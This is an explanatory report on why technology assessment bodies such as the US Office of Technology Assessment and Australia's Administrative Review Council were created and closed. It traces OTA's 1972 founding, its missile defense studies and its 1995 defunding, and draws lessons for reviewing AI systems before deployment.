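# Why Technology Assessment Bodies Were Abolished, and What That Means for Reviewing AI Before Deployment

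## What ex ante review is and how a review body can end

Technology assessment is the structured study of a technology's likely benefits and harms, meant to inform public decisions about it. Several governments have set up expert bodies to do this work, or to examine whole systems of official decisions, and later closed them. The two main cases are the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in the US and the Administrative Review Council (ARC) in Australia. The OTA advised Congress from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. The ARC, which advises the government on how people can challenge official decisions, stopped operating in 2015 and returned in 2024.

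Governments have begun to review automated decision-making systems and frontier models before they are used. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, official decisions about people. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The history of technology assessment bodies offers some evidence of how long such review arrangements last.

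### Technology assessment

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave OTA the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. The office was to identify those impacts, trace cause and effect where it could, look for other methods or programs that might reach the same goal, compare their effects, and point out where research was too thin to support an estimate. An assessment in this sense compares possible courses of action but leaves the choice to someone else. Congress meant to treat OTA's results as "one factor" in its own deliberations.

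*The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a Congressional Research Service report, found no single authoritative definition of technology assessment. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who coined the phrase, described it in 1967 as policy research that uncovers desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, and called it "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment". He wanted to emphasize short-term effects that natural science could measure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, uses a broader definition in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), which includes an innovation's indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy. GAO's assessments may list policy options but do not endorse any. *Governing AI Through Assessment* (Masai, Carta and Arnaldi, 2025) goes further and treats assessment as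 a way to influence how a technology develops, which is more ambitious than briefing a legislature and probably provokes more opposition.

Technology assessment had opponents before OTA existed. Some defenders of free enterprise said that the initials TA stood for "technology arrestment". At a congressional hearing in 1970, an academic critic called the whole exercise "conceptually impossible" because societies are too complex for anyone to trace a technology's effects even in hindsight. He argued that markets should guide technology instead. The National Academy of Engineering also suspected at first that assessments might mainly impede new technology. After trial studies with nearly 50 participants, it concluded that expert task forces could give legislators a better basis for decisions. The participants were judging their own work, so this is modest evidence. Still, the critic's argument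 is strongest against precise forecasts of a technology's effects and weaker against comparing alternatives while acknowledging what nobody knows.

### Before or after, whole or part, advice or permission

Ex ante review takes place before a system goes into use. For example, Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Ex post review follows harm or complaint, as when a public inquiry investigates a rail crash. The two can overlap. Masai and colleagues explain that, under Article 27, the organisation must update its assessment if the system's design, purpose or context changes, which may happen after years of use. Technology assessment has never been purely ex ante either. In 1975 the lawyer Ronald May told the American Bar Association that, in a survey made for the National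 Science Foundation, about nine in ten assessments had started from a problem somebody had already noticed and only one in ten from a new technology.

Reviews also differ in scope. A tribunal carries out individual review when it decides whether an official wrongly refused one claimant a pension. The ARC carries out systemic review when it advises on how appeals against official decisions should work in general. Suppose a department applies a faulty formula to 100,000 people and 500 of them appeal. A tribunal can correct all 500 decisions and leave the formula in place for everyone else. Software makes this problem worse because a program can repeat a single mistake in a rule in every decision it makes.

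Review bodies also differ in power. An advisory body, such as OTA, can report and recommend but cannot stop anything. A gatekeeper is a body whose approval the law requires before a product or program may go ahead, such as a medicines regulator that must license a new drug before a company sells it. A government that abolishes a gatekeeper has to decide what happens to pending applications, and companies that need an answer will press for one. An advisory body is easier to abolish because it has no pending applications, so closing it delays no products.

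Pre-deployment review is ex ante review of an AI model or automated program by someone other than the team that built it. The reviewer may be an adviser or a gatekeeper.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All ex ante review faces a difficulty that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

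Collingridge studied how the second half of the dilemma arises in cases such as nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These technologies had long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, which make mistakes expensive to reverse. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast high demand and build ample capacity to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. A reviewer who arrives late has to judge the technology against conditions it helped create.

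He advised decision makers to keep several options open and to prefer choices whose errors are quick to discover and cheap to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, they should favour low fixed costs. He also wanted scrutiny to continue for as long as debate remained possible, and he distrusted reliance on a few experts. One of his warnings was the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. On this view, a single study at the start is not enough, and the case for a permanent body is fairly strong. But a permanent body needs money every year, which gives its opponents an annual chance to close it.

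The dilemma has critics. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies its assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and questions whether they still hold now that science, technology and innovation are so intertwined. Genus and Stirling report the objection that dividing development into early and late stages is too crude, because people can settle a technology's purpose and meaning while development is under way. They add a complaint that applies to most review bodies: Collingridge never explained how to identify affected people in advance, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests.

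Pre-deployment review falls between the two ends of the timing dilemma. A reviewer can test a finished program before its release, when no one yet depends on it. This is a better position than reviewing a technology before it exists or after people depend on it. But the period is brief, and tests on an unreleased system can reveal only some of what will happen once millions of people use it.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

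Early findings make a difference only if someone with power uses them. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) investigated when that happens by comparing water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice needs salience, credibility and legitimacy.

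Salience is relevance to a choice the decision maker faces, at the time she faces it. Credibility is scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most users cannot check this, so they go by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Legitimacy is the sense that the process was fair and took account of the values and concerns of the people involved. All three depend on who is judging. A state water official may trust a peer-reviewed survey of an aquifer, while a local landowner dismisses it because he thinks the geologists do not know local conditions.

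On this account, advice fails if it falls below a threshold on any one of the three. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that were of little interest to its main intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over credibility, but participants from developing countries began to question an early process that included too few of their scientists.

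Efforts to raise one quality often lower another. If politicians help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Scientists who withdraw to protect their reputation may answer questions that nobody in government has asked. Wider participation can make a process fairer but move the study away from what a particular user needs. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the group's follow-up article, makes a stronger claim, which Erica Goldman quotes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026): "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others."

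One exception was a computer model of an aquifer in southwest Nebraska. Farmers and water managers chose the questions for it, such as how a cap on pumping would affect depletion. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept it under peer review, and local technicians supplied measurements from the wells. The manager of the water district and a county extension agent, who advised farmers on behalf of the state university, carried information between the groups, and both answered to more than one side. By Cash and colleagues' account, the model passed all three thresholds through a collaboration that had begun in the 1970s. In parts of Texas without such go-betweens, local managers were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s but lacked the information to persuade their constituents.

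The framework does not specify where the thresholds lie and has no formula for balancing the three qualities. This makes it easy, after any report has been ignored, to name the quality that it must have lacked. The research also explains whether people use advice, which is separate from whether the adviser survives. A body that nobody uses will have few defenders when budgets shrink, but a body can also get into trouble because people use its work, if a powerful department or industry dislikes the result.

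### How a body can end

The most visible way to end a review body is to repeal the law that created it. The legislature does this by passing a law, usually after a debate and a vote, and bringing the body back requires another law.

A legislature can defund a body while leaving the law that created it in force. The 1972 Act authorised up to $5 million for OTA's first two fiscal years and left later sums to future Congresses, so the office could operate only as long as they funded it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress never repealed the statute. Reviving a defunded body is simpler than reviving a repealed one, at least in law, because it takes an appropriation and some appointments.

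A government can also end a review body by leaving its seats unfilled. Members' terms expire, the responsible minister or official appoints no successors, and eventually nobody remains to hold a meeting. This takes no vote and may never produce a decision that a journalist could report. Legislators can partly guard against this by allowing the remaining members to carry on despite vacancies, as the 1972 Act did for OTA's governing board, but such a clause doesn't help once every seat is empty.

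Absorption moves the body's tasks, and perhaps its staff, into a government department. Ministers can present this as a way to save money, and sometimes it does. The work may continue, but the reviewers now report to the same minister as the officials whose programs they examine, and they may lose the freedom to choose their subjects or publish their findings.

The last way is hollowing out, in which the body survives but loses its leaders, staff, independence or right to publish. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how presidents have done this to US federal agencies. The methods include leaving an agency short of staff and without permanent leaders, sidelining its experts, loading it with busywork and damaging its reputation. Repealing a regulation is a relatively open act that opponents can challenge in court, whereas hollowing out happens in small steps whose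 combined effect may become clear only later. US laws on the civil service, vacancies and the spending of appropriated money do little to stop it, so Freeman and Jacobs expect any effective resistance to come from Congress. Their 2025 paper, *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, applies the idea to a new administration's budget and personnel measures. Their argument concerns agencies under the president. A body inside the legislature is safer from presidential interference but more exposed to the legislature's own budget cuts.

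These categories overlap. Empty seats are often an early stage of hollowing out, and a department may absorb the staff of a body whose statute the legislature has just repealed. A hollowed-out body may even do more harm than an abolished one, because its continued existence suggests that someone is still checking.

### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to every body of this kind:

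- Who wanted it?
- Who used its work?
- Whom did it offend?
- Who could close it?
- By what act did they close it, if they did?
- What was lost?

The people who want a review body are often not the people who later use it, and the body can outlast its founders' careers without gaining new supporters. People who were never angered by its reports, such as a budget committee looking for savings, may also have the power to close it.

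The loss from closing a review body is the hardest thing to establish. A harm that good advice prevented leaves no trace, and other institutions may take over some of the body's work. The best evidence is usually a later failure that the closed body had the mandate and skill to examine. Even then, if the body could only advise, the government might have read its warning and gone ahead.

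## How the US Office of Technology Assessment was created and worked

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s a growing share of the US federal budget went to research and development, and few members of Congress could judge what they were paying for. The problem became acute for the House Committee on Science and Astronautics after President Kennedy promised in 1961 to put a man on the moon. The officials who proposed such programs, and many of the experts who explained them to Congress, worked for the president. George Miller, the committee's chairman, complained in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska said more bluntly that committees often got their advice from the scientists who had thought up a program and would spend the money once Congress approved it. That August he introduced a bill for a congressional office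 of science and technology. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, reports that the bill went to a committee and never reached the Senate floor.

Emilio Daddario, who chaired a new House subcommittee on science, took up the problem. A 1964 study by the subcommittee's staff found that Congress needed technical advice independent of the executive branch, but did not recommend a new agency. It suggested using the National Academy of Sciences more and hiring technically trained people for the committees and the Library of Congress. Daddario's interest then shifted to pollution and other side effects of technology, and from 1966 he promoted technology assessment as a way to anticipate them. His proposal was now meant both to give early warning about technology and to counterbalance the president's experts.

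The second purpose, informing Congress, proved easier to sell. Some critics thought early warning sounded like regulation, and Daddario had to insist that nobody meant to police every new gadget. By 1970 he and his allies were talking mainly about information for Congress. Technical disputes during the Nixon years helped their case. In *Technology Assessment* (1994), Peter Blair, an assistant director of OTA, lists several in which legislators felt outmatched by the executive branch, including those over a supersonic airliner, an antiballistic missile system and the Trans-Alaska pipeline. Blair thought OTA owed its existence to a coalition between a small group who believed in technology assessment and many others who wanted Congress to reassert itself against the White House. Congress's distrust of the White House predated Nixon's presidency. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2004)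 points out that the Johnson administration had repeatedly misled Congress about Vietnam.

By the time the House debated the bill in February 1972, Daddario had left Congress to run for governor of Connecticut. Charles Mosher, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, told members that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". H.R. Gross of Iowa called the proposed office "one more boondoggling board" and asked why GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, could not hire a few people for the job. Mosher replied that GAO examined programs after the fact, whereas the new office would look ahead. Other members worried about their own authority. One objected to describing the office's board as "policymaking", and the bill's manager promptly disowned the word.

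The most important change came from Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat. Before his amendment, the bill gave the board four members of Congress, four public members appointed by the president, the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and the office's director. By Brooks's count, the president would control seven votes and Congress four. His amendment filled the board entirely with legislators. The House adopted it and then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with heavy support from Democrats and Republicans split 76 to 79. Kunkle believes that the bill would have failed without its promise to strengthen Congress against the executive. The final margin was too wide to prove this, but Brooks's amendment passed so easily that members seem to have cared a good deal about who would control the office.

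### What the statute allowed

Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972. Under a compromise with the Senate, the Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber. The chairmanship alternated between the chambers with each new Congress. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could dismiss him early. He sat on the board without a vote. The board also chose ten members of the public for an advisory council, where they served with the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

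Only a congressional committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start an assessment. A chair could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Other legislators had no right to request a full assessment, though in practice any of them could ask for something smaller, such as a briefing or a background paper.

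Federal departments had to supply the information OTA requested. The board could also issue subpoenas by majority vote but apparently never did, according to The New Atlantis. The Act barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so its staff worked from existing research and other people's data.

OTA could only advise Congress, and by custom it avoided recommending a course of action. Its reports set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to the committee. This suited an office overseen by equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, because a recommendation would often have put it on one side of a partisan argument. Some of its supporters found this frustrating. George Brown, a California Democrat on the board, said in 1988 that OTA should at least have the opportunity to name the best option.

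### One assessment from start to finish

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. The program's official name was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and most people called it Star Wars. The House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees asked OTA to assess the technologies involved.

Such requests usually followed conversations between OTA staff and committee aides. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) quotes a Senate aide who said OTA was continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies. Michael Warner, a consultant writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, meant this as a criticism, but an adviser that waits to be asked is likely to get few useful questions. Once a request arrived, the staff considered whether OTA had the resources to answer it and whether interest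 in it was broad and bipartisan. Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member.

The director then sent a proposal to the board, which ordered the missile defense assessment on March 22, 1984. The board asked whether a proposed study concerned an important national issue, whether Congress had real choices to make about it, and whether OTA could add something that others could not. Warner found that the board's meetings averaged less than an hour because OTA staff and the members' aides settled most disagreements beforehand.

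A team of OTA employees researched and wrote each study, and hired contractors to analyse data or carry out case studies. For each large study, OTA also assembled an advisory panel, typically of 12 to 20 experts and representatives of affected groups, which met two or three times. The missile defense panel included an executive from AT&T Bell Labs and a director at Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Warner judged that opponents of SDI outnumbered sympathisers on the panel by about four to one.

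OTA did not ask panel members to agree. Blair explained that if a consensus had been available, Congress probably would not have needed the study. The panel criticised plans and drafts, but OTA alone was responsible for the conclusions, according to its publication *The Assessment Process*. This gave the staff a lot of discretion. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might comment on a draft, and the project team decided which comments to accept. As a check, the director received the final draft with a memo that listed the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's responses.

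The report and the memo then went to the board, which normally took about two weeks to authorise release. By voting for release, the board certified that OTA had followed its process and considered the relevant interests, but did not endorse the findings. Blair recalled a member who voted to release a report on the textile industry and issued a press release the next day attacking some of its options. Some people thought this was hypocritical, but Blair thought it showed the system working, because the member had judged the procedure as a board member and the politics as a representative of his constituents.

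OTA released the missile defense assessment in 1985, after a year and a half of work. Its staff had consulted the two committees and decided to add a companion report on anti-satellite weapons. The main report covered strategy as well as engineering. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*, OTA warned that negotiators could find it extremely difficult to limit offensive weapons unless they also regulated defenses.

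OTA's full assessments took one to two years and, by Blair's figures, cost about $500,000 each in direct expenses. A Congress lasts two years, so the members who received a report were not always those who had asked for it.

### Money, staff and output

OTA's annual budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974, its first, to $21.3 million in 1995, its last full year. The Congressional Research Service calculates that this was roughly a fourfold increase after inflation, with a slightly higher real peak in 1992. From fiscal year 1978, Congress capped the number of permanent employees, first at 130 and eventually at 143. Temporary staff brought the total to about 200 in the 1990s.

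The cap made OTA depend on outsiders. The office counted nearly 5,000 panelists and workshop participants a year, while The New Atlantis puts the number of external experts closer to 2,000. Either figure is large for an agency of this size. Because of this reliance, companies, universities and campaign groups saw drafts and could object before publication.

OTA produced about 750 publications over its lifetime. Only a few hundred were book-length assessments, and the rest included background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. The subjects ranged from nuclear proliferation to hip fractures.

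Some of OTA's reports had traceable effects. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on polygraphs and found no scientific support for using them to screen employees. Congress drew on that work when it restricted employers' use of polygraphs in 1988. In 1994 OTA examined a plan by the Social Security Administration to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. It judged the upgrade sound but said the agency had given too little thought to how the computers would improve its service. The New Atlantis says Congress saved several hundred million dollars by working from OTA's options. GAO had already found problems with the plan, so OTA may not deserve all the credit. Many other reports dealt with matters of passing interest and had little effect.

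### Senator Kennedy and the first directors

OTA began work in early 1974 with Daddario as its director and Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, as the board's first chairman. Kennedy had done much to get the office funded. Conservatives were suspicious of him from the start, and in 1973 the *National Review* warned that he would turn OTA into a political weapon.

The first study did little to reassure them. Kennedy wanted it to help with a dispute in his health subcommittee over whether supposedly identical drugs from different manufacturers were equivalent. The board had planned to hear from the advisory council before approving any study, but the council would not meet for another month and the board went ahead without it. The council never gained much influence. Its chairman, Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, gave up the post in 1975,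 dissatisfied that OTA was concentrating on immediate problems and neglecting early warning.

*O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire* (Norman, 1977) found that most senators on the board had placed their own aides on OTA's staff, which annoyed other OTA officials.

The quarrel became public after Daddario announced his resignation on May 18, 1977. William Safire, a *New York Times* columnist who had written speeches for Nixon, claimed that Kennedy had forced Daddario out to install an aide, Ellis Mottur. Safire's source was the board's vice chairman, Marjorie Holt, a Republican from Maryland, who soon resigned as well. She had lost three arguments with Kennedy. He opposed reappointing Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, to the advisory council. He wanted the council to review OTA's performance, and she expected it to favour him. He also proposed a quick study of the evidence behind a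 planned ban on the sweetener saccharin, which she thought he wanted only to support his own position.

The evidence for a takeover is weak. Daddario had long said that he would stay only until the office was running, and he later denied that anyone had pushed him out. Mottur did not get the job. The board chose Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, from more than 200 nominations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978) records that the board reappointed Bucy in July, after Holt had gone. But Kennedy usually got his way, and a prominent Democrat on the board, like Republicans, accused him of using OTA for his own political purposes. The aides inside the office made such accusations easy to believe. That summer Congress gave OTA about $1.6 million less than it had requested and ordered it to shed staff.

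Peterson took over in January 1978 and ended the board members' control of hiring. Two of them objected, and one privately threatened to halve OTA's budget. Peterson answered that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. He also tried to give the office its own agenda, with a list of priorities that drew on suggestions from more than 5,000 outsiders. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the board, was angry that the list included population growth and contraception. Peterson left in early 1979 to lead the National Audubon Society, an environmental group.

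Accounts of his short tenure differ. Kunkle thinks his bid for autonomy almost ended OTA, while The New Atlantis credits him with saving it. Both may be right, because he sought the freedom to hire staff and to choose subjects. The freedom to hire lasted, but Congress went on deciding most of what OTA studied.

His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, accepted that bargain. He ended the cost overruns on contracts, surveyed committees every year about their needs and kept the office out of party disputes as far as he could. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the recovery to this effort and to the board's distance from the work, including the choice of advisory panels. In January 1988, *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (Reppert, 1988) reported that the office had largely overcome the early suspicions. Gibbons told Reppert that conservatives and business now saw it as neutral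 about technology.

### The missile defense paper of 1984

A short paper that had skipped most of the usual process put that reputation to its hardest test. OTA had hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former OTA employee, to examine the weapons behind Reagan's plan. When he was about halfway through, Republican Larry Pressler and Democrat Paul Tsongas of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA to publish the result before a hearing in April 1984. OTA issued it as a background paper, which required neither an advisory panel nor the board's approval. It cost $29,700, $300 below the limit on what the director could spend without asking the board.

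*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) dealt mainly with lasers, particle beams and similar weapons that would destroy missiles in the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, when the engines are burning. A missile is easier to find and damage at that stage than its warheads are later. But the Soviet Union could shorten the time available. Its SS-18 missile burned for about five minutes, and the American MX for three. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in less than a minute if its designers gave up a quarter of its payload. It would also burn out within the atmosphere, which some beam weapons cannot penetrate. The Soviets could also attack the defensive satellites, build more missiles, or rely on bombers and cruise missiles, which the system would not stop.

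Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was so remote that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it. He reached no such conclusion about less ambitious defenses, which might protect missile silos or make a limited attack harder to plan, but set out the arguments on both sides. He wrote that none of the necessary weapons had yet reached the required performance, even in a laboratory, and that combining them into a reliable system would be a separate and harder problem. His advice that policymakers not count on a near-perfect defense came close to a recommendation, which OTA's full assessments usually avoided.

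Board members received the paper on April 23, and Pressler released it the next day. At the hearing on April 25, Gibbons read long passages from it aloud. Newspapers and opponents of SDI then cited the paper as OTA's official judgment, although its preface explained how a background paper differed from an assessment.

On June 4 William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon said the paper contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. They praised the paper and told him to leave it in print, and OTA refused the Pentagon's request.

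In a paper for Heritage that November, Warner accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting SDI ahead of balanced analysis. He noted Carter's links with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program, and dismissed all three reviewers as unsympathetic to strategic defense. Townes had opposed SDI in public, but Warner offered no evidence about Kent or Perry, whose careers hardly suggest hostility to the Pentagon. Kent was not a complete outsider, however, since the acknowledgments in Carter's paper list him among the people Carter and OTA especially thanked. The paper's critics had interests too, since one of the groups that found technical faults in it was a study team from the SDI office. The reviewers' verdict is decent evidence that the paper was competent, but a panel with at least one supporter of SDI would have been more convincing.

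Warner also alleged that the paper had revealed secrets. Carter and his OTA supervisor had shown a draft to an Army official, who told them it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices. They published the paper without formal clearance. Carter argued that its important points rested on well-known physics. A Defense Department inquiry found nobody at the Pentagon deliberately at fault, and Kunkle concludes that the charge against OTA did not hold up.

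Despite this, Warner did not want to close OTA. He thought Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbies and the executive branch, and he considered OTA's quality controls as careful as GAO's. He proposed that the board approve every publication, that advisory panels be able to veto biased or inaccurate analysis, and that OTA print the comments of any agency whose information it used. Board approval might well have prevented the confusion over whose opinion the paper expressed. Giving panels a veto would have been riskier, because OTA deliberately filled them with people who disagreed with one another.

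In 1988 OTA completed a third and much longer study. It found that the proposed system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. Peter Sharfman, who had supervised Carter's work, said that year that even the SDI office would now accept the 1984 findings. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

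In March 1984, at the meeting that approved the full assessment, Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican on the board, worried that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan questions. Many Republicans still resented the missile defense reports when their party won control of Congress and stopped funding the office in 1995.

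## Why Congress defunded the Office in 1995, and the attempts to replace it

### The pledge to shrink Congress

In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. They had promised smaller government and meant to begin with Congress itself. *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reported in March that congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget. OTA's budget was about $22 million. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican whose Senate subcommittee funded the legislative branch, had already announced that he intended to give OTA nothing.

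Few people with influence over the budget objected. Robert Walker, the new Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said on March 8 that OTA had done "a pretty decent job in some areas" but took too long, and that it probably would not survive. OTA's strongest defender was Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on its board, who said his colleagues were in a "scorch and burn" mode. The House never formally appointed its members of the board for the new Congress, though colleagues still called Houghton the chairman.

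A House subcommittee under Ron Packard, a California Republican, drafted the funding bill and left OTA out. The full Appropriations Committee sent the bill to the floor on June 15. In its report, the committee said that the Congressional Research Service or GAO should take over any of OTA's functions that Congress had to keep, and that the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions could supply the rest. The bill gave the Research Service and GAO no money for the extra work. It held the Research Service's budget level and cut GAO's by 15 percent, as the first step towards a 25 percent cut.

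Dan Greenberg of the Heritage Foundation, which had earlier called for OTA's reform, welcomed the bill that closed it. His *Pay Freeze and Staff Cuts Needed to Perfect Reformist Legislative Appropriation Bill* (1995) praised the abolition of "unnecessary offices and functions" and complained mainly that the bill did not freeze members' pay.

### Three votes in the House

On June 21, the House debated two plans to save OTA (Congressional Record, 1995). Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, wanted to keep it as a separate office with $18.6 million. Houghton proposed moving it into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, with $15 million. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican who backed Houghton, said Houghton's plan would cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and about a third of its budget while preserving its function.

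Houghton took the money from the Library's other work to avoid raising the bill's total, which gave Packard a good argument. Packard said the Library would lose 306 jobs and a quarter of its cataloguing, and that the Librarian of Congress had called him twice in 24 hours to urge a no vote. Fazio answered that the bill was $26 million under its spending limit, so the House and Senate could repay the Library when they negotiated the final version.

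Houghton had offered his plan as a substitute for Fazio's, so the House voted first on replacing Fazio's text with Houghton's, and then on adding the result to the bill. Members approved the replacement by 228 to 201, but within an hour they rejected the result by 213 to 214. Democrats protested that the chair had closed the second vote while two of their members stood in front of him with their voting cards out. From the next day's debate, the two seem to have been Thomas Foglietta of Pennsylvania and Earl Hilliard of Alabama, who had both voted for Houghton's plan in the first vote.

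Between the two roll calls, 23 members, nearly all of them Republicans, switched from supporting Houghton's plan to opposing it, and nine switched the other way. The 23 gave no reasons on the floor. Packard told the House the next day that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was strongly against the plan, so leadership pressure is a likely explanation.

The dispute caused an uproar. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, defended the way the chair had run the vote but conceded that many members, especially Republicans who had sided with Houghton, "felt that their victory had been snatched from them". AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that House leaders then agreed to cancel the result. On June 22 the House voted again and adopted Houghton's plan by 220 to 204, with about 30 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats in favor.

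The House passed the amendment, but it never became law. The Congressional Research Service states in its history of OTA that the amendment "was not passed", a mistake probably caused by the one-vote defeat that the House later set aside. The Congressional Record, under *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), lists the final tally and the members on each side. Later in the same debate, Packard complained that "the last amendment that passed" had cost the Library $16.5 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee also wrote that the House had adopted the amendment, in a passage that the Research Service quotes.

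### The conference and the closing date

The Senate committee rejected Houghton's plan, arguing that OTA and the Research Service worked so differently that a merger "would substantially harm" the latter. It did not fund OTA separately either. On July 20 Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to restore the office on the Senate floor. The Senate set his amendment aside by 54 votes to 45, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from the newsletter of the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA).

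A conference committee of members from both chambers then had to settle the differences. Each chamber could only accept or reject the committee's version as a whole, so a small office was unlikely to be saved after the conference. Houghton's plan had a poor advocate there in Packard, who had managed the bill in the House and had already said, "I'm going to fight to shut it down in conference".

The negotiators agreed on July 27 to end OTA, as AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995) reported. When the Senate took up the agreement, a supporter of the bill said the House had "receded to the Senate's position", according to the Congressional Record. The negotiators took the $15 million back from the Research Service, restored the Library's funds and set aside $3,615,000 for an orderly shutdown, according to figures printed in the Congressional Record for the House debate. COSSA says they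 agreed with Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury" the country could no longer afford.

In June 1995, OTA was working on weapons proliferation, the human genome project, air traffic control, nuclear waste and advanced telecommunications networks. It stopped work in late September, when the fiscal year ended. President Clinton vetoed the first funding bill in October, but the cut became law on November 19 through a second bill, the *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). The money for closing the office ran out by February 1996 at the latest.

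### Duplication, slowness and bias

Packard argued mainly that OTA duplicated other agencies. He said the Research Service had a science division and GAO had scientific staff, who could "do the same thing as OTA." Mack added that OTA collected information that was already public and that other agencies could gather, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, answered that each of these agencies had its own job. GAO employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists", the Research Service was busy with members' requests, and the Congressional Budget Office dealt with budgets. He also expected all of them to face smaller budgets, extra duties or both, and the bill before him already did this to GAO. In 2006 Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point about the National Academies, whose committees usually try to agree on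 a recommendation. He wrote that many members of Congress would rather see the options and their drawbacks and choose for themselves.

The agencies' later record supports Inouye. The Research Service never received OTA's money or staff, and GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. If OTA had merely repeated other agencies' work, closing it should not have left a seven-year gap. There was some overlap, as with the Social Security Administration's computers. But Packard also complained that OTA had refused to study the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator on which the government had lost billions of dollars. That complaint weakened his case that OTA was redundant, because it implied that Congress had not gotten the information it needed elsewhere.

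Opponents had also made the charge of duplication before OTA existed. A House subcommittee looked into it in 1978 and concluded that no other part of Congress could do OTA's job. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who then chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the office, said his colleagues kept raising it with him. The charge gave members a respectable reason to vote against OTA in 1995, but it does not explain why they did so that year.

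The complaint that OTA was slow is better founded. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that a report could take 18 months or more because of OTA's thoroughness and rounds of outside review. Walker said in 2001 that reports too often arrived "well after the decisions had been made", and that late reports, whatever their intellectual value, did not help the Congress that had paid for them.

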